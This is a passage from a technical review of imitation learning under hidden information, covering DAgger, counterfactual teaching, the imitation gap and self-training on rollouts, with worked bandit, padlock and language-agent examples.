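For a decade before Ortega and colleagues wrote their report, robotics researchers had been asking demonstrators to label the learner's own trajectories. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm called FORWARD, which trains a separate policy for each time step, in order. The first policy learns what the demonstrator does at step 1. The designer then runs that policy, asks what the demonstrator would do in the resulting situations, and trains the policy for step 2 on the answers. Each later policy learns from situations that the earlier policies produced. A task of a thousand steps therefore needs a thousand policies, and the designer cannot stop training before the last one.

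*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presented DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which needs only one policy. In its simplest form, the demonstrator performs the task first and a policy trains on those trajectories. That policy then performs the task, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The designer adds the new labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

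Swamy and colleagues describe counterfactual teaching as equivalent to FORWARD when the loss is log loss. The main difference is that counterfactual teaching trains one network on all time steps at once, so the early predictions are still changing while the later ones are learned. This doesn't change the target, because the best prediction for a given history doesn't depend on how often the learner reaches it.

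FORWARD and DAgger were developed in response to compounding error, in which one mistake leads to others. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator visits. Over T steps, it can make up to T²ε extra mistakes on average, which is 10 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. If a policy instead has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the bound is uTε, where u is the most mistakes that a single wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the bound is 0.1.

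Both bounds are zero when ε is zero, so a perfect predictor doesn't need the extra labels when nothing is hidden. Ortega and colleagues say that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but that when information is hidden, the labels stay necessary however good the predictor is.

Later work has made the original motive for DAgger look weaker and the motive from hidden information look stronger by comparison. Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth in T comes partly from older loss functions and analysis. When the demonstrator is deterministic and one policy is shared across time steps, cloning with log loss already achieves linear growth, and no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on it without further assumptions. They expect such methods to keep some advantages in practice, such as when the right policy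 is easier to represent on the learner's own trajectories. However, none of this carries over to a hidden θ.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), makes a similar distinction. They discuss driving models that start to brake and then keep braking because the previous action predicts the next one so well in the recordings. Other researchers had called this a causal error, but Spencer and colleagues blame limited data and limited models. They argue that every relevant variable was visible in the published test cases, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data that covered every situation. They accept that if a cause were unobserved, cloning would fail even with infinite data.

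They call the driving problem covariate shift, which means that a model meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Self-delusion does not fit this description if the input is the history alone. After "arm 3, nothing", the right answer is 0.267 when the demonstrator made the pull and 0.138 when the learner did. Reweighting the recordings so that each history counts as often as the learner meets it would correct a covariate shift, but the recorded answer for this history would still be 0.267. The description does fit if the input is the history together with θ, which the learner never receives, because the demonstrator's answer to each such pair never changes. This is why Swamy and colleagues can treat missing information as a kind of covariate shift without contradicting the causal account.

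This difference matters for DAgger, which keeps the demonstrator's own trajectories as its first batch of data. These add correct labels when nothing is hidden, but they train the network toward the deluded prediction when θ is hidden. If the demonstrator plays 10,000 bandit episodes and the learner another 10,000, the two rows of the table above merge, and the demonstrator names arm 3 in 420 of 2,200 cases. The network therefore gives arm 3 a probability of 0.191, which is between the deluded answer and the correct one. After nineteen batches from the learner, the figure falls to 0.143. Trajectories from earlier versions of the learner do not cause this error, because none of those versions had access to θ.

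Ross and colleagues also let the demonstrator take control at random for some steps in later batches, to keep an untrained policy from spending time in irrelevant situations. Each step under the demonstrator's control adds an informed action to the history. Their guarantee requires the demonstrator's average share of control to fall towards zero during training, so the resulting bias also fades, although they imposed this condition for other reasons. A designer who suspects hidden information could remove the bias immediately by using only the first action of each demonstrator trajectory, when the history contains no actions. FORWARD never has this bias, because the learner's policies produce all of its histories.

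### Text, where either party may write the next word

In the bandit, the learner always pulls the arm and the environment always supplies the reward, so a symbol's position in the history determines who produced it. This isn't true of conversations, where the third word may come from either the user or the model, and the correct way to interpret it depends on who produced it.

This is where the 64 pasts of three binary symbols come from: there are 2³ = 8 texts, and 2³ = 8 ways to assign the authors of each. For a single text, the predictions

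P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) and P(x₄ | do(x₁), x₂, do(x₃))

can all differ, so Ortega and colleagues recommend training each word in both its observed and its intervened form. When the user writes the word, the model learns to predict the real word, by factual teaching. When the model writes it, an informed demonstrator reveals what it would have written instead. For ten binary symbols the number of pasts rises from 1,024 to 1,048,576. A real network doesn't need a separate lesson for each, because it generalises between similar histories, and authorship changes only between turns and not at every word. But it does need examples of both kinds.

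The model also needs to be able to distinguish an informed writer's text from its own. If the same text can come from either, and nothing in the input shows which, one input has two right answers. A model trained on the mixture learns a weighted average of them, like the 0.191 in the bandit.

Counterfactual teaching would change what a language model does after it guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell". Suppose such guesses are right one time in ten. In training, the model writes "Maxwell", and a writer who has looked up the paper supplies the next words. Nine times out of ten, the name is wrong and the writer corrects it. The model therefore learns that a correction is likely to follow its own guess, whereas a model trained only on human text would go on to describe Maxwell's career. The taught model would still guess, because it learns to imitate the informed writer, who states names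 confidently.

Ortega and colleagues do not discuss whether the turn markers in chat systems could carry the distinction between x and do(x). Their proof suggests that the markers could, although this is an inference and not an established result. A network can treat a word inside an assistant turn as a different symbol from the same word inside a user turn, so all 64 pasts would be distinct inputs. What the marker comes to mean, though, depends entirely on who wrote the assistant turns during training.

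Designers commonly train chat models to imitate example conversations in which people wrote the assistant's turns. Those writers could look things up and knew what they meant to say next, so the network learns that text after the assistant marker is good evidence about θ. When the model later reads its own turns after the same marker, it is as deluded as before, and perhaps more so if the example writers were more reliable than the average author on the web. To teach the network that assistant turns are not evidence about θ, the designer would have to let the model write the assistant turns in the history and ask an informed writer only for the continuation.

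Even then, the marker would sometimes indicate the wrong author. Some systems let a developer write the opening of the assistant's answer, perhaps after checking the facts, and a model that discounted this text as its own would ignore good evidence. Conversely, a user might paste one of the model's earlier guesses into a question. Because the model has learned to condition on text in user turns, it would treat the guess as evidence. The user's choice to paste the guess is real evidence, but the model still wrote the words.

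## How well does labelling the learner's own trajectories work?

In theory, a learner that acts and receives an informed demonstrator's labels learns the interventional policy. Swamy and colleagues studied what the learner gains from this method, using a bandit problem, a set of theorems and two simulated robots. They call the method on-policy imitation, and call training on the demonstrator's recordings off-policy imitation.

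### A bandit with unreliable feedback

Swamy and colleagues tested two learners on a bandit with five arms, one of them correct. After each pull the bandit signalled "right" or "wrong", but some signals were false. The demonstrator knew the correct arm but sometimes pulled another. Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates, ran 100 trials at each setting, and checked after 2,000 pulls whether each learner made more mistakes than the demonstrator. Both learners used exact Bayesian formulas instead of trained networks. The off-policy learner counted its own pulls as evidence about the correct arm, and the on-policy learner did not. Both also made random pulls at the demonstrator's error rate, so neither stopped trying the other arms.

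The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator except when exactly half the signals were false. Such signals contain no information, so the problem has no solution. The off-policy learner either matched the demonstrator or fell into the endless repetition described earlier, which Swamy and colleagues call the latching effect. A small change in either error rate could start or stop the repetition.

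The change is so abrupt because the effect of each pull compounds. Suppose the demonstrator is right 90% of the time, and the learner starts with a wrong arm. Every time the off-policy learner pulls that arm, it multiplies the odds of that arm over any one other arm by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. If 1% of the feedback signals are false, the feedback divides those odds by about 90 per pull on average, so the learner soon gives up the arm. If 5% are false, it divides them by only about 14, and the delusion grows. Over 2,000 pulls, a net factor of 1.01 per pull comes to more than 400 million, and a factor of 0.99 comes to less than one in 500 million, so the learner almost always ends up either rejecting the arm or convinced that it is right.

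The same arithmetic explains why a noisier demonstrator helps the off-policy learner. If the demonstrator is right only 60% of the time, as in the earlier bandit, each pull multiplies the odds by only 6, and feedback with 5% false signals easily outweighs that. Swamy and colleagues explain the effect in terms of trajectories. A demonstrator who makes more mistakes behaves more like a random player, so the recordings contain more histories like the learner's own. The drawback is that the learner copies a worse demonstrator.

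### Early and late mistakes

The theorems compare the average reward per step of the demonstrator and the learner in a task of T steps, as T grows without limit. The learner's early mistakes therefore don't affect the comparison, provided that it catches up later.

The results depend on two properties of the task. The first is identifiability, which means the learner can infer from a long enough history everything about θ that matters for judging an action. (Formally, for every relevant quantity that depends on θ, such as the value of an action, there is some function of the history alone whose expected output approaches it.) The second is recoverability, which concerns the damage from a single mistake. As in the earlier bound on compounding error, u is the largest loss that one action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, here measured in reward. In the bandit, a wrong pull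 loses at most one reward, but if a robot can fall off a cliff, one step can lose all the remaining reward, so u grows with T.

For an identifiable task, the main theorem bounds the long-run gap in average reward like this:

on-policy gap ≤ u · ε_on(∞)

off-policy gap ≤ ε_off(1) + ε_off(2) + ε_off(3) + …

ε_on(t) is the learner's error at step t on its own trajectories, and ε_on(∞) is the error that remains in the long run. The off-policy error, ε_off(t), is the error at step t on the demonstrator's trajectories, including any error from not yet knowing θ. An on-policy learner that eventually works out θ therefore has a gap of zero, however badly it started. In the off-policy bound, an error at step 1 is never dropped from the sum. The proof has to count it in full because accuracy on the demonstrator's trajectories doesn't guarantee anything about how the learner will act once it has left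 them. When θ is hidden, early errors are unavoidable, so even a perfect clone has no guarantee of closing the gap.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound, containing only the long-run error, for methods that let the learner act and then compare its behaviour with the recordings, without asking the demonstrator anything. In these theorems, training on its own trajectories protects the learner, and labelling those trajectories is one way to use them.

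Swamy and colleagues add an example in which an off-policy learner fails, because an upper bound alone doesn't prove that such learners do. At step t, the learner steps off a cliff with probability 1/(t+1) and earns nothing from then on. Its error at each step shrinks towards zero, but so does its chance of surviving, which is 1/(t+1) after t steps. Over a long task, it therefore earns almost nothing. The example is a case of compounding error with a mistake that the learner can't undo, and it contains no hidden information. The evidence that self-delusion can cause an equally lasting loss comes from the bandit.

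### Running at an unknown speed

Trained networks are a harder test than exact formulas. The running task in which a longer memory made cloning worse used a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with a four-legged one called Ant. The learner received no information about the target speed for the first 200 steps, and then received the speed itself.

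On both robots, behavioural cloning was trained on 25 recordings of up to 1,000 steps. DAgger started with the same recordings and collected nine more batches of 20 or 25 trajectories. Both methods were allowed the same amount of compute, and each had one version that received only the current state as input and another that also received the last few states and actions.

Access to history made cloning worse on Ant too. DAgger showed no comparable drop in performance on either robot, and late in the episode, DAgger with history predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately than DAgger without it. When the Ant learners received the target speed, every method's error fell, and DAgger's fell the most.

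These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate self-delusion. DAgger trained the network on situations that the network's own mistakes had produced, which also protects against compounding error. It also kept the demonstrator's 25 recordings, which made up 10% to 12% of the trajectories and pulled the network slightly towards the deluded prediction. The networks were trained on squared error, so they learned average actions instead of probabilities, although an average is a reasonable guess for a running speed.

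### Why the learner never looks first

Even a perfectly trained learner has a limitation, which follows from the formula for the interventional policy. Ortega and colleagues point out that following this policy amounts to Thompson sampling: the learner draws one value of θ from its current belief and does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true. (Strictly, Thompson sampling takes the best action for the value drawn, so the two coincide when the demonstrator always does that.)

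Thompson sampling suits bandits because pulling an arm that may be the best also tests whether it is. In other tasks, the learner has to take some actions only to gain information, which an informed demonstrator never needs to do. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a classic example with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. The player can also listen first, which reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 0.1.

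The demonstrator knows where the tiger is, so it opens the correct door at once and earns 1. For a learner without that knowledge, the best plan is to listen and then open the correct door, which earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Under counterfactual teaching, half of the labels before any action are "left", half are "right" and none are "listen". The formula gives

P(listen) = P(listen | tiger left) · 1/2 + P(listen | tiger right) · 1/2 = 0 + 0 = 0.

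The trained learner therefore opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average. It has no false beliefs and gives each door the correct probability. If somebody made it listen during training, it would also learn from the labels how to respond correctly to what it heard. It can learn everything from this demonstrator except that listening is worth 0.1.

A second version of the game removes listening and raises the reward for the left door to 2. The trained learner still chooses at random and earns 0.75 on average, although always choosing left would earn 1. The labels specify the correct action for each θ, but not how much reward it earns.

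### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named this problem the imitation gap, which is the difference between the policy of a teacher with privileged information and the policy a student can learn by imitating it. They prove that the student learns the average of the teacher's policy over the situations that look the same to the student. The proof holds regardless of whose behaviour led to those situations. Labelling the student's own trajectories therefore corrects the weights in the average, but the student still learns an average.

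Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the smallest possible KL divergence between teacher and student, averaged over θ, equals the mutual information between the teacher's action and the information the student lacks. Mutual information is the amount that either one reveals about the other. For the tiger problem, this minimum is ln 2, or one bit, and further training on the same labels cannot reduce it.

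Averaging can also waste many steps. In the "lighthouse" problem of Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short distance. A sensible agent picks a direction and keeps to it. The teacher knows where the goal is, so its labels are "left" in half of the episodes and "right" in the other half, and the student learns to move left or right with equal probability at every step. If the corridor extends ten cells each way and the student sees one cell ahead, it needs 81 steps on average to see an end, while the sensible agent needs nine. In a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther.

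In an extreme case from *PAST* (2026), the student must write a string of identical binary digits. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's own attempt, which is random, and recommends that digit at every position. When the teacher writes the string itself, it always succeeds. But the student's earlier digits give no information about the last one, so the labels at each position average out to equal chances of 0 and 1. The untrained student already picks digits with those chances, so it learns nothing. With ten digits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

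Behavioural cloning would solve this task. In recordings of the teacher writing alone, every digit repeats the first, so a clone would choose its first digit at random and then repeat it. Its belief about the secret digit would be unfounded, but the task rewards consistency, whatever the secret digit was. Removing self-delusion therefore corrects the learner's beliefs but doesn't necessarily increase its reward.

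### When to use reward instead

Reinforcement learning can close the gap, because a learner that tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward can discover that listening helps, but this may take too long. Weihs and colleagues show this with a task in which the agent chooses among doors. One door always gives a reward of 1, but only after the agent enters a long code that it has to discover by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. Imitation led to an average reward of −0.59, because the students opened the risky doors at random. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, because it never found the code.

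The paper's own method, ADVISOR, sets the balance between labels and reward in each situation. It trains an auxiliary network only to imitate the teacher from what the student can see. The student trains on labels where this network matches the teacher, and mostly on reward where it can't. The weight on the labels is e^(−αD), where D is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary network's, and α is a constant that the designer sets. In the tiger problem, D is ln 2 before listening, so with α = 4 the labels get a weight of 1/16 and the student is nearly free to discover listening through reward. After listening, D is zero and the student copies the teacher.

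ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in the door problem. In a realistic simulation of walking to a given point indoors, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. At finding an object of a given type, it succeeded 30% of the time, which was no better than reinforcement learning (32%) but better than imitation (14%).

However, the weighting rule can train the student to skip information it needs. Suppose the teacher always walks straight to a junction before turning left or right, and a map on the wall behind the starting point shows which way to turn. The student can predict the first few labels perfectly, so ADVISOR would train it to copy them and walk away from the map.

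More recent experiments show that DAgger can perform poorly when the teacher sees more than the student. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) tested a navigation task in which the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The student has to turn and look, which the teacher never does. Students trained by DAgger reached the goal 15% of the time. In a second task, only the teacher knew which of four corners held the goal, and DAgger students found it 38% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached the goal 100% of the time in both tasks. When the students had the teacher's observations, DAgger matched or came close to the teacher, so the missing information was the cause.

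Their remedy is to change the teacher. Two networks translate the teacher's observations and the student's into a shared code that keeps only what both can see. The teacher learns from reward using that code alone, so it has to search for the goal as the student would. Students that took over its policy succeeded 100% of the time in both tasks. To check that the code hid the target corner, a separate network predicted the corner from the teacher's code and was right 25.4% of the time, when guessing gives 25%. The idea resembles the masked demonstrators of Zisselman and colleagues, except that a program learns what to mask.

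Li and colleagues also change the teacher, by training it alongside the student and repeatedly pulling it back to what the student can copy. In the second tiger game, both start by choosing at random. The teacher then learns from reward to make better choices for both doors, but it improves more for the left one, which gives twice the reward. The student copies the average of the teacher's choices and comes to favour the left door slightly. The teacher restarts from the student's behaviour, and over many rounds the student learns to choose left every time. Li and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version of the method, the student's updates are equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The privileged information makes the learning signal less noisy without changing what the student finally learns.

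An informed teacher is still often the better choice when the learner's ordinary observations soon reveal what it needs to know. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 16 tasks, using a DAgger student that worked from visual input and a teacher that knew the exact state. DAgger was not better on every task, but it had a clear advantage on the hard ones and gave more consistent results.

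Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trace part of the difference to randomness in how the hidden state changes. When it changes predictably, each observation reduces the learner's uncertainty about it, but random changes keep adding new uncertainty. In simulated walking tasks without added noise, DAgger did better than reinforcement learning and needed less computing time. As Song and colleagues added more random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. This suggests that a hidden θ that stays fixed for a whole episode, as in the bandit, is a favourable case for labels.

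Song and colleagues also found that students with a moderate level of motor noise learned better from teachers trained with more noise than from teachers trained with the students' own noise level. The reason must differ from the one in the bandit, because these students saw only observations and no past actions, so there were no recorded actions to misread. They suggest that a teacher trained with noise acts more alike in similar states, so a student that can't tell those states apart loses less by averaging the teacher's actions across them. They did not study tasks in which the student has to take extra actions to gather information.

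For language models, the action that gathers information is often a web search. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using a search tool. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives extra facts and scores the student's actions. Giving the teacher the relevant fact lowered its score for 63% of 396 searches that had helped the student reach the right answer.

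Sun and colleagues therefore score each search twice, once with a teacher that is given the fact and once with a teacher that is told only which fact is missing. Before the search, they estimate how reliably the student could state the fact unaided. The less reliably it could, the more weight they give the second score. Compared with an earlier method that always gives the teacher the evidence, their larger model searched 7% less on simple questions and 3% more on questions that require several facts. Its average accuracy over seven test sets rose only from 47.2% to 48.0%. The correctness of the final answer still determines whether an action gains or loses credit, and the teacher's scores only adjust how much.

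## Can a model cure itself by training on its own rollouts?

Douglas and colleagues argue that a model that acts, observes the real outcomes and trains on that record can lose its delusions without a demonstrator to label its rollouts. This holds for the model's predictions of outcomes, but its choice of actions does not improve without an outside signal of which actions were good.

### What real outcomes teach

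Take the shortest possible task, in which the demonstrator sees θ, takes one action a and gets an outcome o. A model that trains on recordings without θ learns

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ) · P(a | θ) / P(a).

The delusion comes from the ratio P(a | θ) / P(a). In a record of the model's own rollouts this ratio is 1, because the model chose a without seeing θ, and the frequency with which o follows a is

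Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ) = P(o | do(a)).

Ordinary training on that record teaches the model to make the interventional prediction. The same argument applies to longer tasks if we replace P(θ) with the posterior over θ given the earlier outcomes.

In the five-armed bandit, retraining a deluded model on its own rollouts lowers its predicted probability of a reward on the first pull from 0.55 to the correct 0.35. After one failed pull of arm 3, retraining corrects the predicted probability of a reward on a second pull of that arm from 0.625 to 0.288. Rollouts from a deluded policy work for this because that policy had no access to θ either.

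The designer doesn't have to know θ or show it to anyone, but the world has to draw a new θ for each rollout, independently of what the model does, and return a real outcome. If θ were the same in every rollout, the model would learn only that one value. A simulator or a live service can meet these conditions, but a file of recordings can't.

### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. The padlock opens when the switches match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change at random. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The demonstrators know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on records of their games. Each record listed the starting positions,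 the flips and a marker for success. The model could learn the ten fixed positions from these records, but not the five that changed.

A smaller version with three secret positions illustrates the delusion. Suppose the three switches start at 000 and the model flips them one after another. A demonstrator who has flipped all three is always finished, so the model predicts with nearly 100% probability that the lock will now open. But 000, 100 and 110 have already failed, which leaves five possible codes and a one in five chance that 111 is correct.

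The trained model then played the game itself. The researchers marked a game as a failure if the model missed the code, and fine-tuned the model on these records. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on random flips, for as many steps as the two stages combined.

| Training | Delusion measure | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Demonstrations, then own rollouts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
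| Random play only | – | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's forecast of success and the correct forecast. If the true chance of success is 25%, a model that is certain of success would score 1.386, and one that gives success a probability of 53% would score about 0.18. The fine-tuned model was therefore still overconfident, but much less so.

The change in games won could be due to chance. The three percentages match 1,667, 1,746 and 5 wins out of 10,240 games, and the difference of 79 wins between the first two is about one and a half standard errors. A player with 15 flips could do better by setting the ten known switches, which takes five flips on average, and using the remaining flips to try new combinations of the other five. It would see 11 of the 32 combinations on average and win about 34% of its games.

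Douglas and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help the model win, because the model has now been trained on the results of its own attempts and can pick better strategies when the designer asks for a winning game. The gain was probably tiny because the rollouts came from a model that predicted that it had won after one pass through the switches, so they would have contained few long searches. Without more of these to learn from, the fine-tuned model learned that the lock was probably still shut but not how to respond.

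The demonstrations supplied nearly all of the skill, as the 0.05% for random play shows. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the two stages should be combined, since a model can learn the structure of a task from plentiful recordings and then lose the delusion with a modest amount of practice.

### Why the choices stay the same

Training a model on its own actions does not change its policy. After one failed pull of arm 3, the deluded bandit learner pulls arm 3 again in 26.7% of its rollouts, so training on any number of these rollouts will not move that rate towards the interventional rate of 13.8%.

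Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, state the general reason in one line. If a model samples y from its own distribution p and then trains on y, the expected gradient is

Σ_y p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The outcomes in a rollout escape this result because the world produced them, and they can differ from what the model predicted.

Training can improve a model's actions only if some signal favours certain actions over others. A demonstrator's labels provide this signal directly. Rewards also provide it, as in the reinforcement learning of language models, and the simplest way to use them is to train only on successful rollouts. If the bandit learner trains only on runs in which the pull after the failure is rewarded, its probability of returning to arm 3 falls from 0.267 to 0.223 after one round and to 0.124 after four. The probability drops below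 the interventional value of 0.138 and continues towards zero because the filter selects for reward rather than for matching the demonstrator's behaviour.

Training only on successful rollouts can distort the model's beliefs about outcomes. In the prize-or-frog problem, half of the learner's successful rollouts open box 1, half open box 2, and all of them contain a prize. This is the same dataset that the demonstrator produced, so a model that learns outcomes from it will again expect a prize from any box it opens. The failures have to stay in the data used to train outcome predictions, even if the designer leaves them out when training the actions.

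Marking the failures, as in the padlock experiment, keeps them in the data but doesn't fully remove the problem. To get good play, the designer puts the success marker at the start of the record and lets the model continue. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on it gives the model false information about θ. A prize-or-frog model that reads "success" at the start and then opens box 1 will infer that the prize is in box 1, although the designer added the marker only as a goal.

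### Text that nothing has answered

A language model can produce large amounts of text without getting any response from the world. Ortega and colleagues conclude that if this text goes into a web corpus and the model trains on it again, the text will only confirm the model's delusions.

In the example of the guessed author, suppose the model writes a thousand passages about research papers, each of which names an author at random and then describes that person's career. Within these passages, the name does predict the career, so training on them confirms the model's habit of inferring the career from the name. Only corrections from readers, which the passages don't contain, would show that most of the names were wrong.

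The zero-gradient result implies that training a model on its own rollouts should on average leave the delusion unchanged. In practice, it can make the model more confident. Sumit and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter language model answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own unchecked answers, for five rounds. On a separate multiple-choice test, its accuracy hardly changed (57.3% before, 56.7% after), but its confidence rose. Its accuracy on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

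The researchers traced the growing confidence to two common shortcuts. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that answer instead of towards its whole distribution, and the sampling procedure cut off unlikely words. With both shortcuts, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied they are, fell by 60% over four rounds. Without them, it stayed level, although the researchers ran that version only once. In another single run, keeping only the answers the model was most confident about made the overconfidence worse, so a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a filter based on real success.

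This experiment measured confidence in single answers and did not test whether the model treats its own earlier words as evidence. It shows how unanswered text affects a model in general, so it supports the claim about self-delusion only indirectly.

### When a model underestimates its own next moves

Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, which occurs even when nothing in the world is hidden. An incoherent model makes a false assumption about who will choose its future actions, rather than a false inference about the past state of the world, as in self-delusion.

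Their example is a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

Suppose a model trains on players who choose at random, and the designer then asks it for the moves of a winner. One random game in eight is all diamonds and wins. Four in eight start with a heart, and half of those win. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would always play two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. But its first choice reflects how rarely random players win after a diamond, even though the model itself would always win from there.

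Retraining on the winning games corrects this, because the later games come from a player who does finish well:

| Rounds of training on winners | Probability of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the good opening rarer, but from then on its odds double every time.

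Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges to an optimal policy in any finite task that ends in success or failure, provided that the initial policy gives every action some probability in every state. In a task with a single action, the formula after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · P(success | a)^k,

where π_0 is the initial policy. An action with even a slightly better chance of success wins out eventually, but if it was rare at the start, this may take many rounds. The gap between how the model plays normally and how it plays when the designer asks for success shrinks to zero in the limit, and they use this gap as their measure of incoherence.

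The theorem assumes that the player can see the full state. It also applies to a task with a hidden θ if the whole history is treated as the state, because rollouts that each draw a new θ produce outcomes with the correct frequencies after any given history. Repeated filtering would then lead to the policy that earns the most reward without seeing θ, which would include searching for information when that is useful. In the padlock game, this would be the systematic search that the model failed to learn in one round.

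In a test on tic-tac-toe, researchers trained a model with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games. They then prompted it to win and had it play 10,000 games as first player against a random opponent. They fine-tuned it on those games and repeated the cycle once. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the model's average score as first player rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. Its score as second player, which the fine-tuning games never covered, rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and stayed there after the second.

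Part of this gain may have come from the model learning during fine-tuning how its real opponent behaved. A list of all possible games contains one game for each immediately winning move but many for a move that lets play continue, so players in the list seem to pass up wins far more often than a random player would. The measure of incoherence did not settle the cause of the gain. When the model played first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, but the theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit.

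Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might keep both faults on purpose. A model that imitates a powerful agent might be easier to oversee if it is mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. Their own results make this approach look fragile. In the padlock game, 2,000 training steps removed most of the delusion, and anyone who trains the model on its real interactions would remove it without trying. The delusion also did little to limit that model, which won about as often with it as without it. Overseers would also have a model that is confident about things it has not seen.

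### Language agents that try other actions

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest tests of learning from outcomes without reward. They trained language models as agents to navigate websites, use software tools and complete tasks in text-based worlds. At each step of a demonstration, they had the agent try several actions that the demonstrator had not taken, and recorded what happened. For household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, trying eight alternatives per step turned 21,031 demonstrated steps into 189,279 examples.

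The agent trains on these examples in two ways. In implicit world modelling, it first learns to predict the result of each action, and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In self-reflection, it reads the demonstrator's action, the alternatives and all their results, and explains why the demonstrator's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by that action.

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with all three models tested. World modelling added 0.9 to 18.4 points and self-reflection added 0.6 to 15.0, with the same number of training steps as imitation. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation with the full set.

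When an agent explained the demonstrator's actions without trying any alternatives and seeing their results, training on those explanations lowered its success from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the unchecked explanations.

It is less clear that the gains come from removing self-delusion. Zhang and colleagues define their tasks as fully observed, so their theory contains no θ. The tasks themselves differ, as the results for a model with 8 billion parameters show:

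| Benchmark | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection | Extra information behind the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 | where the objects are |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 | unclear |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 | none apparent |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | none apparent |
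| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 | selection of successful runs |
| SearchQA (web questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 | selection of successful runs |
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 | none apparent |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | selection of successful runs |

The largest gains are on TravelPlanner and WebShop, where the demonstrators apparently saw nothing that the agent couldn't see, so curing self-delusion can't explain those gains. On three other benchmarks, the demonstrators were AI agents without special knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the agents' successful runs. Like the filter in the prize-or-frog problem, this removes unlucky guesses, so the recordings that remain look as if the demonstrator had known the right choice in advance.

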